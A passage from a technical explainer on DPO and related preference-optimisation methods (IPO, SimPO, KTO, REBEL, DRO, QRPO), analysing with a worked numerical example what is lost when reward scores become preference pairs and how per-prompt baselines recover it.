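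This is the ordinary loss for a yes-or-no classifier. The value of I can also be a fraction, such as the share of labellers who preferred the first response, but it still describes a pair of responses. Everything else in the formula comes from the two models or from β.

The loss function in the code published by Rafailov and colleagues has the same structure. It takes the log-probabilities under the two models, the positions of the preferred and rejected responses, and β. The "rewards" it returns are the implicit rewards, computed from the log-probabilities. In one experiment, the group had a sentiment classifier that could score any film review. To use it with DPO, they sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings and turned the scores into six preference pairs per opening. They also ran PPO directly on the classifier's scores.

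The gradient of the loss shows how DPO recovers information about the size of a reward gap from labels alone. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, it is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The gradient for each pair pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down. It is weighted by the probability that the current policy's implicit rewards give to the wrong choice. This weight is 0.5 for every pair at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference policy, and falls as the policy learns to separate the two responses. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight can make the model's output degenerate.

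At the optimum in the running example, a label preferring A to C has a weight of 0.27, and one preferring C to A has a weight of 0.73. Bradley–Terry labellers give the first label 73% of the time and the second 27%, so their updates cancel and the policy stops changing. If the true gap were larger, labellers would choose C less often, and the balance point would move further towards A. DPO therefore learns about the size of the gap only from how often labellers disagree. The weight reflects the policy's current error, not how much better the preferred response is. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, says that DPO treats every pair equally in this sense, and that some variants try to use richer labels.

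*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) expresses the optimum in terms of the training data. If π_w is the distribution of preferred responses and π_l the distribution of rejected ones, the loss has zero gradient when

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Before normalisation, DPO with β = 0.5 multiplies a response's reference probability by four if the response is twice as common among the preferred responses as among the rejected ones, and by one if it is equally common in both groups.

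Subtracting the two implicit rewards cancels Z, so a pair constrains only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. Jiang and colleagues point out that multiplying both probabilities by the same number leaves the loss unchanged. Suppose the dataset in the running example compares only A with C. The optimal policy gives them 0.647 and 0.035, but halving both gives the same loss and leaves 0.66 for B, which no labeller has judged. Adding comparisons of B with C would fix this, because reward differences add up along a chain of comparisons. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses this argument to prove that, at the minimum of the loss, the implicit reward equals the true one plus a constant for each prompt. Real datasets usually contain only a few of the enormous number of possible responses to each prompt, so the pairs leave most of the distribution unconstrained,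 and probability can move to responses that appear in no pair.

### Why DPO can represent any reward but not learn from any score

Rafailov and colleagues also prove a theorem that seems to contradict the claim that DPO is restricted. If β is positive and the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability, then for any reward function r, exactly one policy has an implicit reward equal to r up to a shift that depends only on the prompt.

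By the rearranged formula above, subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward leaves β log(π*/π_ref), where π* is the optimal policy for that reward. This is an implicit reward, and only one policy can provide it. If the implicit rewards of two policies differ by a shift f(x), then one policy equals the other multiplied by exp(f(x)/β) for every response. Since the probabilities of both policies sum to 1, the multiplier must be 1, so the shift is zero and the policies are identical.

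In the running example, the rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0 become 0.129, 0.029 and −0.871. The rewards 11, 10.9 and 10 become the same three numbers, because adding 10 to every reward also adds 10 to β log Z. Losing this shift doesn't matter, because it affects neither the Bradley–Terry preferences nor the optimal policy.

The theorem applies to a unit test as well as to a learned reward. Suppose the three responses are programs, and A and B pass the test while C fails. A policy with probabilities 0.605, 0.363 and 0.033 has implicit rewards of 0.095, 0.095 and −0.905, so the passing programs score exactly 1 higher than the failing one. The policy can represent this reward perfectly. But the DPO loss cannot use a record that A passed the test until someone pairs A with C and labels A as better.

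The theorem shows that replacing a reward model with a policy doesn't restrict which rewards can be represented. This is consistent with DPO's need for pairs of responses, because that need comes from the loss, which determines the form of the training data.

#### Limits of the theorem

The theorem requires a suitable reference policy and an unrestricted choice of policy, and both requirements can cause problems in practice. Language models normally give every response a positive probability, but it may be tiny. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) warn in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated for these low-probability responses.

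A neural network also can't represent every possible policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that when the network can't represent the optimal policy, DPO learns the reward that best fits the preferences out of the rewards the network can represent. That fit gives more weight to pairs that appear more often.

Suppose a network can't tell A from B, so it multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor. Under the KL-regularised objective, the best such policy has an implicit reward gap of 0.9625 between these two responses and C. This gap is the average of A's and B's rewards, weighted by their reference probabilities. DPO gives a gap of 1.0 if trained only on A–C pairs and 0.9 if trained only on B–C pairs, so the policy depends on which comparisons were collected. The differences are small here because A and B have similar rewards. *Semiparametric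 Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that a policy can fit preferences well and still be poorly calibrated, though its theorems assume that the network can represent the optimal policy.

### What DPO's relatives take as input

Researchers have changed almost every part of DPO's loss, but most of the resulting methods still learn from comparisons.

The smallest extension replaces pairs with rankings. The *Plackett–Luce model* treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the labeller picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking a response is proportional to exp(r). In the running example, a labeller would produce the ranking A, B, C with probability 0.44 × 0.71 = 0.31. Each choice is between responses to the same prompt, so Z cancels again. With two responses, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Rafailov and colleagues derive a DPO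 loss for rankings, although Lambert says developers use it far less than the pairwise version.

**Identity preference optimisation (IPO)** also takes pairs but does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. Azar and colleagues designed it to fix a weakness in DPO that appears when labellers always agree. If everyone prefers A to C, widening the reward gap between A and C always lowers the DPO loss, whatever the value of β, because no finite gap makes the labels certain. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) shows that in a simplified model with two responses, DPO's gap grows without limit, though ever more slowly, while IPO's settles at a fixed value. If labellers sometimes disagree, DPO's gap settles too.

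IPO's objective, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) presents it, is the probability that the policy's response beats one from a fixed comparison policy μ, minus a KL penalty with coefficient τ:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

This is the same KL-regularised objective with a different reward, the response's average chance of winning. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it in this way, using the reference policy as μ. The same rearrangement as in DPO leads to a squared loss on pairs:

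$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

IPO's optimum stays finite because a chance of winning can't exceed 1. Suppose every labeller in the running example ranks A first, B second and C third. DPO would push A's probability towards 1. With τ = 0.5 and the reference policy as μ, IPO would stop at 0.73 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.08 for C. The result depends on μ because a response is more likely to win when the opponents drawn from μ are weak. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses the closed-form solution to study μ's effect separately from that of the reference policy.

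**SimPO and ORPO.** Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the reference policy. Its implicit reward is β times the average log-probability per token, and its loss asks the preferred response to win by a margin γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

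SimPO has no partition function to cancel, but it still needs pairs because its loss, like DPO's, is a Bradley–Terry likelihood. Removing the partition function is therefore not enough to let a method learn from single scores. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) also works without a reference policy. Its loss is the usual supervised loss on the preferred response plus a term that compares the odds of the two responses, so it combines supervised fine-tuning and preference learning in one stage.

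Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) is the exception because it takes single responses marked good or bad. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that KTO maximises a measure of utility from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value gains and losses, instead of the likelihood of preferences.

| Method | Input | Frozen reference policy? | Targets the KL-regularised objective? |
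|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Labelled pairs | Yes | Yes |
| DPO with Plackett–Luce | Rankings | Yes | Yes |
| IPO | Labelled pairs | Yes | Yes, with the chance of winning as the reward |
| SimPO | Labelled pairs | No | No |
| ORPO | Labelled pairs | No | No |
| KTO | Single responses marked good or bad | Yes | No, though its utility includes a KL term |

Raheja and Pochhi describe all these methods as special cases of one objective, ΨPO, which they define as any convex function of the difference in log-ratios. This description can hide the differences in the last column. In the original definition, which Jiang and colleagues reproduce, Ψ transforms the probability of winning inside a KL-regularised objective. SimPO and ORPO do not fit that definition because they have no reference policy.

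A "yes" in the last column describes the solution each method aims for, not a limit on the policy throughout training. The DPO and IPO losses contain no KL term and use the reference policy only in the log-ratios, whereas PPO applies a KL penalty to every response it samples. Raheja and Pochhi suggest that this is why DPO overfits more easily than PPO. Jiang and colleagues argue that neither DPO nor IPO really enforces the KL constraint on ordinary datasets, because the pairs constrain too few responses. Their alternative adds a separate loss that keeps the model likely to produce the responses in its supervised training data.

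## What is lost when scores are turned into preference pairs?

A developer who has a reward function can still use DPO by converting the scores into preference pairs. The usual method is to sample several responses to each prompt, score them, then store the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) did this with five responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored by a learned reward model. The scores can also come from rules. *Pointer-Augmented Autoregressive Generation of Patent Claims with Joint Topology and Content Decoding* (Yoo, Wu and Cao, 2026) scored generated patent claims from 0 to 4.5 on features such as the number of claims and the references between them. It paired the best candidate with the worst only if their scores differed by more than a set margin. Adding pairs that included the real patent's claims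 brought the total to 5,417 pairs for 2,000 patent descriptions.

Storing only the best and worst responses distorts the data. If the reference policy in the running example writes five responses, the stored pair is A over C in 64% of cases, A over B in 29% and B over C in 3%. In the remaining cases, all five responses are the same. B is therefore rejected about ten times as often as it is preferred, although its reward of 0.9 is almost as high as A's. Storing every pair, as Rafailov and colleagues did with film reviews, reduces that ratio to 2.5.

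### Information missing from the labels

Turning scores into preference pairs discards the size of the difference between them. If option A scores 0.1 higher than B and 1.0 higher than C, both pairs get the same label. *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan and Knottenbelt, 2025) criticizes DPO for using only which option is better and ignoring how much better it is.

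Ties are lost too. If programs A and B both pass a unit test, neither is better, so the usual conversion produces no pair. The tie still contains information, because equal rewards mean that training should leave the ratio of A to B at its original 5 to 3. Ties don't have to be dropped, though. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out that DPO's way of writing a reward gap in terms of the policy doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry model, so that model can be replaced with one that allows for ties.

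The labels also omit how good the responses are overall. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that the two responses in a pair may both be good or both be bad. It argues that a model should imitate both good responses and forget both bad ones, but DPO pushes the two apart either way. If A and B had earned 0.1 and 0 instead of 1.0 and 0.9, with C still at 0, the label for A over B would be unchanged. The optimal policy would then give A and B a combined probability of 0.82, compared with 0.965 under the original rewards and 0.80 under the reference policy.

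### Hard labels and infinite gaps

DPO infers the size of a reward gap from how often labellers disagree, but a fixed scoring function produces no disagreement. If it scores A above both B and C, it ranks A first every time in both comparisons. Every label is then a *hard label* (exactly 1 or 0), and repeating the comparisons doesn't reveal the size of either gap.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proposed IPO for this case, because the DPO loss then has no minimum at any finite reward gap, whatever the value of β. The true reward gap between A and B is 0.1, which gives a loss of 0.644. A gap of 5 lowers the loss to 0.007 but makes A about 37,000 times as likely as B, whereas the optimal policy makes it only twice as likely. If training on hard labels for all three pairs continued to the limit, the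 policy would always answer A and would score lower on the KL-regularised objective than the untrained reference policy.

β does still affect training that stops early. A gap of 5 in implicit reward multiplies the odds of A against B by about 22,000 at β = 0.5, but by only 2.7 at β = 5. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, conclude that β can slow the approach to the degenerate solution without changing the solution itself. How far the policy ends up from the reference then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β.

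Human preference data can also fail to show how strong a preference is when each pair has few labels. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that 80% of people prefer. Three labellers have a 51% chance of all choosing it, and a single labeller always produces a hard label. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) adds that DPO can fit a near-certain preference even when the true preference is close to 50%.

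RLHF with a separate reward model is less prone to this problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that reward models trained on hard labels underfit them in practice. The scores stay finite, partly because developers regularise the reward model, so the KL penalty still limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. Converting scores into preference labels is especially wasteful when the scores come from an existing reward function, because they were already finite.

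Hard labels also don't ensure that the preferred response becomes likely. Fisch and colleagues analyse a dataset in which each response appears in only one pair and the policy can set each response's probability separately. In this case, a policy minimises the DPO loss if it gives every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response a nonzero probability. Such a policy can give almost all its probability to responses outside the dataset.

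They also study a toy model that ignores word order. Each step of DPO lowers or leaves unchanged an upper limit on the preferred response's probability. Probability moves towards text that repeats whichever word most distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one. If "the cat sat" is preferred to "the dog sat", the model drifts towards "cat cat cat". Real language models depend heavily on word order, so the toy model illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict what they will write.

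### Soft labels

A developer can avoid infinite gaps by keeping the DPO loss and replacing the hard label with a fraction p. The score gap determines the right fraction:

$$p = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Let d be the gap in implicit reward between the two responses, and let p be the sigmoid of their score gap. The derivative of the loss with respect to d is σ(d) − p, so the loss has its only minimum at a finite value of d, where d equals the score gap.

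In the running example, the label is 0.525 for A over B and 0.731 for A over C. The policy that minimises the loss makes A 2.04 times as likely as B and 18.5 times as likely as C. Only one distribution over the three responses has those ratios, and it is the optimal policy of the KL-regularised objective.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove the general result for preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model. It is doubtful that people's preferences follow it, but the labels here do because the developer uses that model to compute them. The scores don't need to describe anyone's preferences. For example, a pass and a fail on a unit test, scored 1 and 0, also give a label of 0.731.

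A soft label is equivalent to having unlimited simulated labellers. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* treats the number of votes for a response as a binomial count with an average of p times the number of comparisons. A developer could instead draw random hard labels, marking C as better than A 27% of the time, which would give the same loss on average but with more noise.

The repair works only for responses that the pairs cover and policies the network can represent. The logistic function also flattens when score gaps are large. Gaps of 10 and 12 give labels of 0.99995 and 0.99999, so a developer with widely spread scores would gain little from the difference between those labels.

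### Regression on the score gap

REBEL, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, trains on the gap itself. Like DPO, it takes two responses to the same prompt so that the partition function cancels, but it uses a squared loss:

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right] - \big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]\right)^2$$

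The first bracket is the change in the two responses' relative log-probability, and the second is their score gap. The coefficient 1/η plays the role of β, and π_t is the policy after t rounds of training. In each round, REBEL samples new responses, scores them with any reward function that returns a number, and fits the policy to the score gaps. One response in each pair normally comes from the current policy, and the other can come from the same policy or a stored dataset.

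If η is 2 and the first round fits the gaps exactly, REBEL reaches the optimal policy for β = 0.5 in the running example. The second round starts from that policy instead of the original model. Its solution gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.710, 0.285 and 0.005, the optimum for β = 0.25. Repeated rounds therefore weaken the pull towards the original model. A developer who wants to keep that pull has to add a penalty to the reward or limit the number of rounds.

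Exact fits are unrealistic for a language model, so Gao and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. If the regression error is small on the sampled responses, REBEL can compete with any policy that the sampler *covers*. The sampler covers a policy if it can write every response that the policy can. The bound worsens as the largest ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the sampler's probability grows. In the running example, this ratio is 1.29 for the optimal policy when the samples come from the reference policy, but it would be infinite if the sampler never wrote B.

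The closest test of the gap's value compares REBEL with iterative DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. Iterative DPO used a reward model only to label which of two summaries was better, while REBEL used the gap between the same model's scores. With 2.8-billion-parameter models, REBEL's summaries beat human-written ones 70.2% of the time, against 63.1% for iterative DPO, at nearly the same KL divergence from the supervised model. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt use the same kind of regression for robot control and navigation, so the method is not specific to text.

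**Reward-model distillation.** Fisch and colleagues use almost the same loss offline. They keep the original reference policy fixed and train the policy so that its implicit reward gaps match those of an explicit reward model. The stored responses need no preference labels. The developer scores them once with the reward model, before training, so the reward model can be much larger than the policy without slowing training.

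Fisch and colleagues prove that this loss recovers the optimum of the KL-regularised objective if the data cover every prompt and response and the rewards are finite. The proof doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model. They also show that IPO is the special case in which every preferred response scores 1 and every rejected one scores 0. IPO therefore keeps the gap finite but still uses the same target whether A is preferred to B or to C.

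That single target creates contradictions between pairs. Suppose the data contain A over B and B over C, and IPO's target for each gap is one unit. The two comparisons put A two units above C. Adding the correct comparison of A over C, which also has a target of one unit, shrinks that distance to 1.33 units, even though it is further evidence that A is better. Real score gaps don't conflict, because they add up. If A scores 0.1 above B and B scores 0.9 above C, then A scores 1.0 above C.

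Fisch and colleagues distilled reward models trained on the same preference data that DPO used. They built sets of 30,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, varying how often the longer summary won, from 20% to 80% of the time. The "oracle" reward model that had labeled the pairs also scored the results. The distilled policies beat both DPO and IPO when the longer summary won half the time or less. In that range, the best version generally used five reward models with different length biases, plus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

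Distillation helped only slightly on ordinary helpfulness data. A policy distilled from a single reward model beat the supervised model in 65.6% of comparisons, against 64.2% for DPO, and each won 48.2% of their direct comparisons. These reward models were trained only on binary labels, so distillation added no new measurements of the gaps between responses. It probably helped mainly by regularising the policy, which would explain why the benefit was largest when the data were biased.

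**Adjusting the weight of a pair.** Yoo and colleagues keep hard labels but multiply each pair's loss by a weight that falls as the rejected response's score rises. In the running example, with scores from 0 to 1, A over B would get a weight of 0.1 and A over C a weight of 1.0. They report that the model's output collapsed when all pairs had equal weights, and that a control with weights of matched size did not produce the full benefit. *SP^2DPO* (2026) instead gives each pair its own β, based on the meaning and reliability of the preference. Both methods change how strongly training responds to a pair, but with hard labels, there is still no finite gap that minimises the loss.

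### Ratings alongside preference labels

Viano and colleagues assume that the developer has both a preference label and a *rating gap*, which estimates how much better the preferred response is. They derive three losses from this combination. Writing Δ_θ for the difference in log-ratios between the preferred and rejected responses, and Δ_r̂ for the rating gap, the first is rating DPO (RDPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RDPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\Delta_\theta - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\Delta_{\hat r}\right)$$

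The derivation adds the rating to the unknown reward behind the preference labels, and a smaller β₁ gives the rating more weight. If the ratings equal the true rewards, RDPO counts the same reward twice and the effective KL coefficient becomes ββ₁/(β + β₁). In the running example, with β and β₁ both at 0.5, Bradley–Terry labels would lead to the optimum for β = 0.25. RDPO also keeps DPO's logistic loss, so hard labels still push the gap towards infinity. The theory avoids this by considering only policies with bounded gaps, and a penalty that encourages bounded gaps improved results for two of the models.

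Rating IPO (RIPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, which is a shifted form of the distillation loss. The third method, maximum-likelihood RDPO (ML-RDPO), adds the DPO loss and the distillation loss together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ML\text{-}RDPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_\theta) + \frac{(\Delta_{\hat r}-\beta\Delta_\theta)^2}{2V}$$

This assumes that rating gaps are normally distributed around the true gap, with variance V. It also assumes that the label and the rating gap are independent for a given prompt and pair of responses. That second assumption fails when a program computes the label from the ratings, because the label then adds no information beyond the ratings.

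The table shows the implicit reward gap that minimises each loss for a single pair. Labels are hard unless marked as soft. The ratings equal the true rewards. The table uses 0.5 for β, β₁ and IPO's τ, and 0.01 for V.

| Loss | A over B (true gap 0.1) | A over C (true gap 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, hard labels | Infinite | Infinite |
| DPO, soft labels | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| IPO | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| REBEL (first round, η = 2), distillation | 0.1 | 1.0 |
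| RDPO | Infinite | Infinite |
| RIPO | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| ML-RDPO | 0.105 | 1.003 |

Accurate ratings should also reduce the amount of data needed. With a reward gap of 10, a Bradley–Terry labeller would choose the worse response about once in 22,000 comparisons. A method that uses only labels needs these reversals to measure the gap, so the known error bounds for such methods grow exponentially with the largest possible reward. Viano and colleagues prove a bound for ML-RDPO that grows only polynomially. This bound assumes bounded rewards, independently sampled pairs and a policy class that contains the optimal policy. For RDPO, they prove an error bound that matches the smaller of the label-only bound and the rating error, but only if the developer sets β₁ according to error levels that are unknown in practice.

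The tests used Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, trained on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with ratings from GPT-4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4's on two sets of prompts. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six tests and came second or third in the others. ML-RDPO won two, and an earlier method that also uses ratings won the remaining one. Distillation on the ratings alone did worse than the best combined method in every test, so keeping the score gap does not guarantee a better model.

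Some of RDPO's advantage over DPO may come from weaker regularisation. Both used β = 0.1, but RDPO also used β₁ = 0.1, which makes its effective coefficient 0.05 if the ratings are accurate. The variation given with the paper's summary averages is across the three base models, not across repeated runs.

Viano and colleagues tested the effect of noisy scores more directly by swapping the ratings of the preferred and rejected responses in up to 30% of pairs. RDPO's performance fell quickly at β₁ = 1/40, where the ratings counted heavily, but was almost unaffected at 1/10. ML-RDPO can also use pairs without ratings, and it beat DPO when only half the pairs had ratings.

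### What no pair can supply

Binary labels cause the infinite gap, the confusion of small differences with large ones, and the loss of ties, which a soft label of 0.5 or a regression target of 0 would represent exactly. A developer who still has the scores can avoid all three problems and keep the pairwise format.

The overall level of quality is harder to recover, because subtracting one score from the other removes it even when the gap is exact. Jiang and colleagues point out that in DPO and IPO a pair controls only the ratio of two probabilities, and the same is true with soft labels and regression. If the data contain only A and B, a correct gap of 0.1 is consistent with a combined probability of 0.965 or 0.0965.

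Two bad responses with equal scores pose the same problem. Their gap of zero keeps the ratio of their probabilities fixed but doesn't train the model to make both less likely, so prompts where every sample fails contribute almost nothing to training. Viano and colleagues acknowledge that their methods use only rating gaps, and leave how to use the individual ratings as an open problem. Using A's score of 1.0 directly would require a baseline for the prompt, such as an estimate of β log Z(x).

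## Can an offline method learn from single scored responses?

Yes, but it needs a baseline for each prompt, because a score of 0.9 may be good for one prompt and poor for another. Under the KL-regularised objective, the right baseline is β log Z(x), the term that cancels when DPO subtracts one response's reward from another's. A developer who knew this baseline could train on single scores by ordinary regression:

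$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\left(r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

The first two terms set a target for the last, which is the policy's implicit reward for the response. In the running example, β log Z is 0.871, so a record that A earned 1.0 gives a target of 0.129. The policy meets this target by raising A's probability from 0.5 to 0.647, its optimal value, without any record of B or C. Two equally worthless responses to one prompt would both get negative targets, whereas a pairwise method would only hold the ratio of their probabilities fixed.

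### Why Z(x) is hard to estimate

The partition function is a sum over every possible response, but it is also an average over the reference policy's responses:

$$Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

A program can therefore sample responses from the reference policy, score them and average the exponentials. But when β is small, rare high rewards dominate the average.

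Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference policy also generates a fourth response, D, once in 1,000 attempts, with a reward of 2.0. The exponential is about 22,000 for A and 485 million for D, so D alone makes up 97% of Z. A sample of 100 responses has a 90% chance of not including D. Without D, the estimate of β log Z is about 0.95, and the regression raises A's probability from 0.5 to 0.82. With the true value of 1.31, A's probability should fall to 0.02.

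*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* calculates the error for normally distributed rewards. If their standard deviation is σ, a reliable estimate takes far more than exp(σ²/β²) samples per prompt. For σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the paper puts this at roughly 10⁴⁰. (The exponential is e¹⁰⁰, which is nearer 10⁴³, but either number is out of reach.)

Z is easier to estimate in some cases. At β = 0.5, the same exponential is only 55, so a few hundred samples would give a fair estimate. Pass-or-fail rewards are also much easier, because no response can score above 1 and the developer only has to estimate the pass rate p. Z is then 1 − p + p·exp(1/β). With β = 0.1 and a pass rate of 10%, 20 samples usually give an estimate of β log Z within about 0.1 of the true value, 0.77. But in 12% of cases, none of the 20 responses passes, so the estimate is 0.

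### Learning the baseline with a second network

In *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) train a second network, V(x), to predict β log Z(x). Their method, direct reward optimisation (DRO), puts V(x) into the regression above and trains both networks on the same squared error. They designed it for data such as a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one response, which is far more plentiful than labelled pairs.

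The loss provably has a unique optimum if the data cover every response that the reference policy can write. At that optimum, the policy is optimal and V(x) equals β log Z(x). Thumbs-up data usually cover far fewer responses. If the only record for a prompt is that A earned 1.0, the loss is zero when V is 0.871 and A's probability is 0.647. It is also zero when V is 1.0 and A's probability stays at 0.5. Which of these solutions training reaches depends on what the network has learned from other prompts.

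V(x) resembles PPO's critic, but its errors do more harm. A wrong baseline in PPO adds noise without changing the average update, because the responses come from the current policy. Richemond and colleagues point out that with stored responses, a wrong baseline biases the result. Suppose the dataset in the running example contains A, B and C at the reference policy's frequencies, but V is fixed at 0. The regression then gives them probabilities of 0.58, 0.32 and 0.09 instead of 0.647, 0.318 and 0.035, making the worthless C more than twice as likely as it should be.

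The experiments used T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback. PaLM 2, another language model used as the judge, preferred DRO's responses to KTO's in 63.4% of comparisons for the smaller model and 57.5% for the larger. KTO accepts only good-or-bad labels, so the team marked each response as good if its score was above the batch average. DRO used the full score, so its advantage could come from the extra information as well as the algorithm.

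DRO is also less simple than DPO because in practice it needs separate networks for the policy and V, as PPO does. When the two shared a network, the win rate against the supervised model fell from 76.6% to 55.5%.

### Changing the objective

KTO avoids Z(x) by maximising something other than the KL-regularised reward. It compares each response's implicit reward, r̂, with a reference point, z. The reference point is β times an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, shared across a batch. Leaving out the weights that let developers stress one kind of label, the utility of a response is

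$$u(x,y) = \begin{cases}\sigma(\hat r(x,y) - z) & \text{if } y \text{ is good}\\ \sigma(z - \hat r(x,y)) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

Training pushes the implicit reward of good responses above z and that of bad responses below it. The logistic function flattens at both ends, so responses already far on the correct side of z have little further effect. Prospect theory inspired both this shape and the reference point z.

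KTO suits thumbs-up data, but numerical scores need a cutoff to separate good responses from bad. In the running example, a cutoff of 0.5 labels both A and B good, so KTO ignores the difference between them. A cutoff of 0.95 gives B the same label as C. KTO also shares DPO's problem with hard labels, because the utility of a bad response keeps rising as its probability approaches zero. Richemond and colleagues object that KTO in effect assumes the same partition function for every prompt in a batch, which biases the policy. Their criticism is fair if the goal is the KL-regularised optimum, but KTO optimises a different objective.

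**Hybrid objectives.** Another approach keeps a preference loss and adds an offline reinforcement-learning term for the scores. Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024), in *Unified Preference Optimization*, do this for goals that preference data rarely cover, such as reading level. Their method, UPO, can add the term to DPO, KTO or a similar loss. The added term, which training maximises, is

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\big(R(x,y)-V(x)\big)\right)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

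R is the extra score, V(x) is a learned baseline, and α and γ set how much the score counts. The term trains the policy to imitate stored responses, giving more weight to those with higher scores. With α = 1 and a baseline of 0.77, the weights in the running example are 1.58 for A, 1.30 for B and 0.21 for C. If these responses appear in the dataset as often as the reference policy would produce them, training on this term alone leads to the optimal policy. The term doesn't need Z, because the policy's probabilities always sum to 1.

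The drawback is that every weight is positive, so if the only stored response to a prompt is C, this term makes C more likely, however low its score. The regression at the start of this section would make a low-scoring C less likely. Weighted imitation therefore depends on having better responses to the same prompt, even though it doesn't explicitly pair them.

Badrinath and colleagues tested UPO on five models with 1.4 to 13 billion parameters. The scores came from a toxicity classifier and a reading-level formula, and the preference loss came from KTO. On the 10% of prompts most likely to provoke unsafe text, UPO's responses were less safe than the dataset's preferred response in 28.2% of checks, compared with 39.2% for DRO and 45.7% for KTO alone. GPT-4 preferred UPO's responses to the dataset's preferred response 32.3% of the time, compared with 29.6% for DRO and 22.4% for DPO.

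The result shows that an offline method can use a black-box score, but it is weak evidence about how the methods rank. DPO and KTO both did worse than the supervised model they started from, which scored 29.4%. The team used the same settings for every method as far as possible, so some baselines were probably poorly tuned. The team also left out PPO and other on-policy methods because of the resources they require.

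### QRPO: a reward with a known Z(x)

Quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO) keeps the regression and changes the reward. It replaces each score with its *quantile*, the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher:

$$q(x,y) = P_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(r(x,y') \le r(x,y)\big)$$

A response that beats 90% of the reference responses gets 0.9, whether the original scores ran from 0 to 1 or from −50 to 50. If the scores are continuous, the quantiles of the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This follows from the definition, since 30% of responses fall in the bottom 30%. Z is then the average of exp(q/β) over a uniform distribution:

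$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{q/\beta}\,dq = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right)$$

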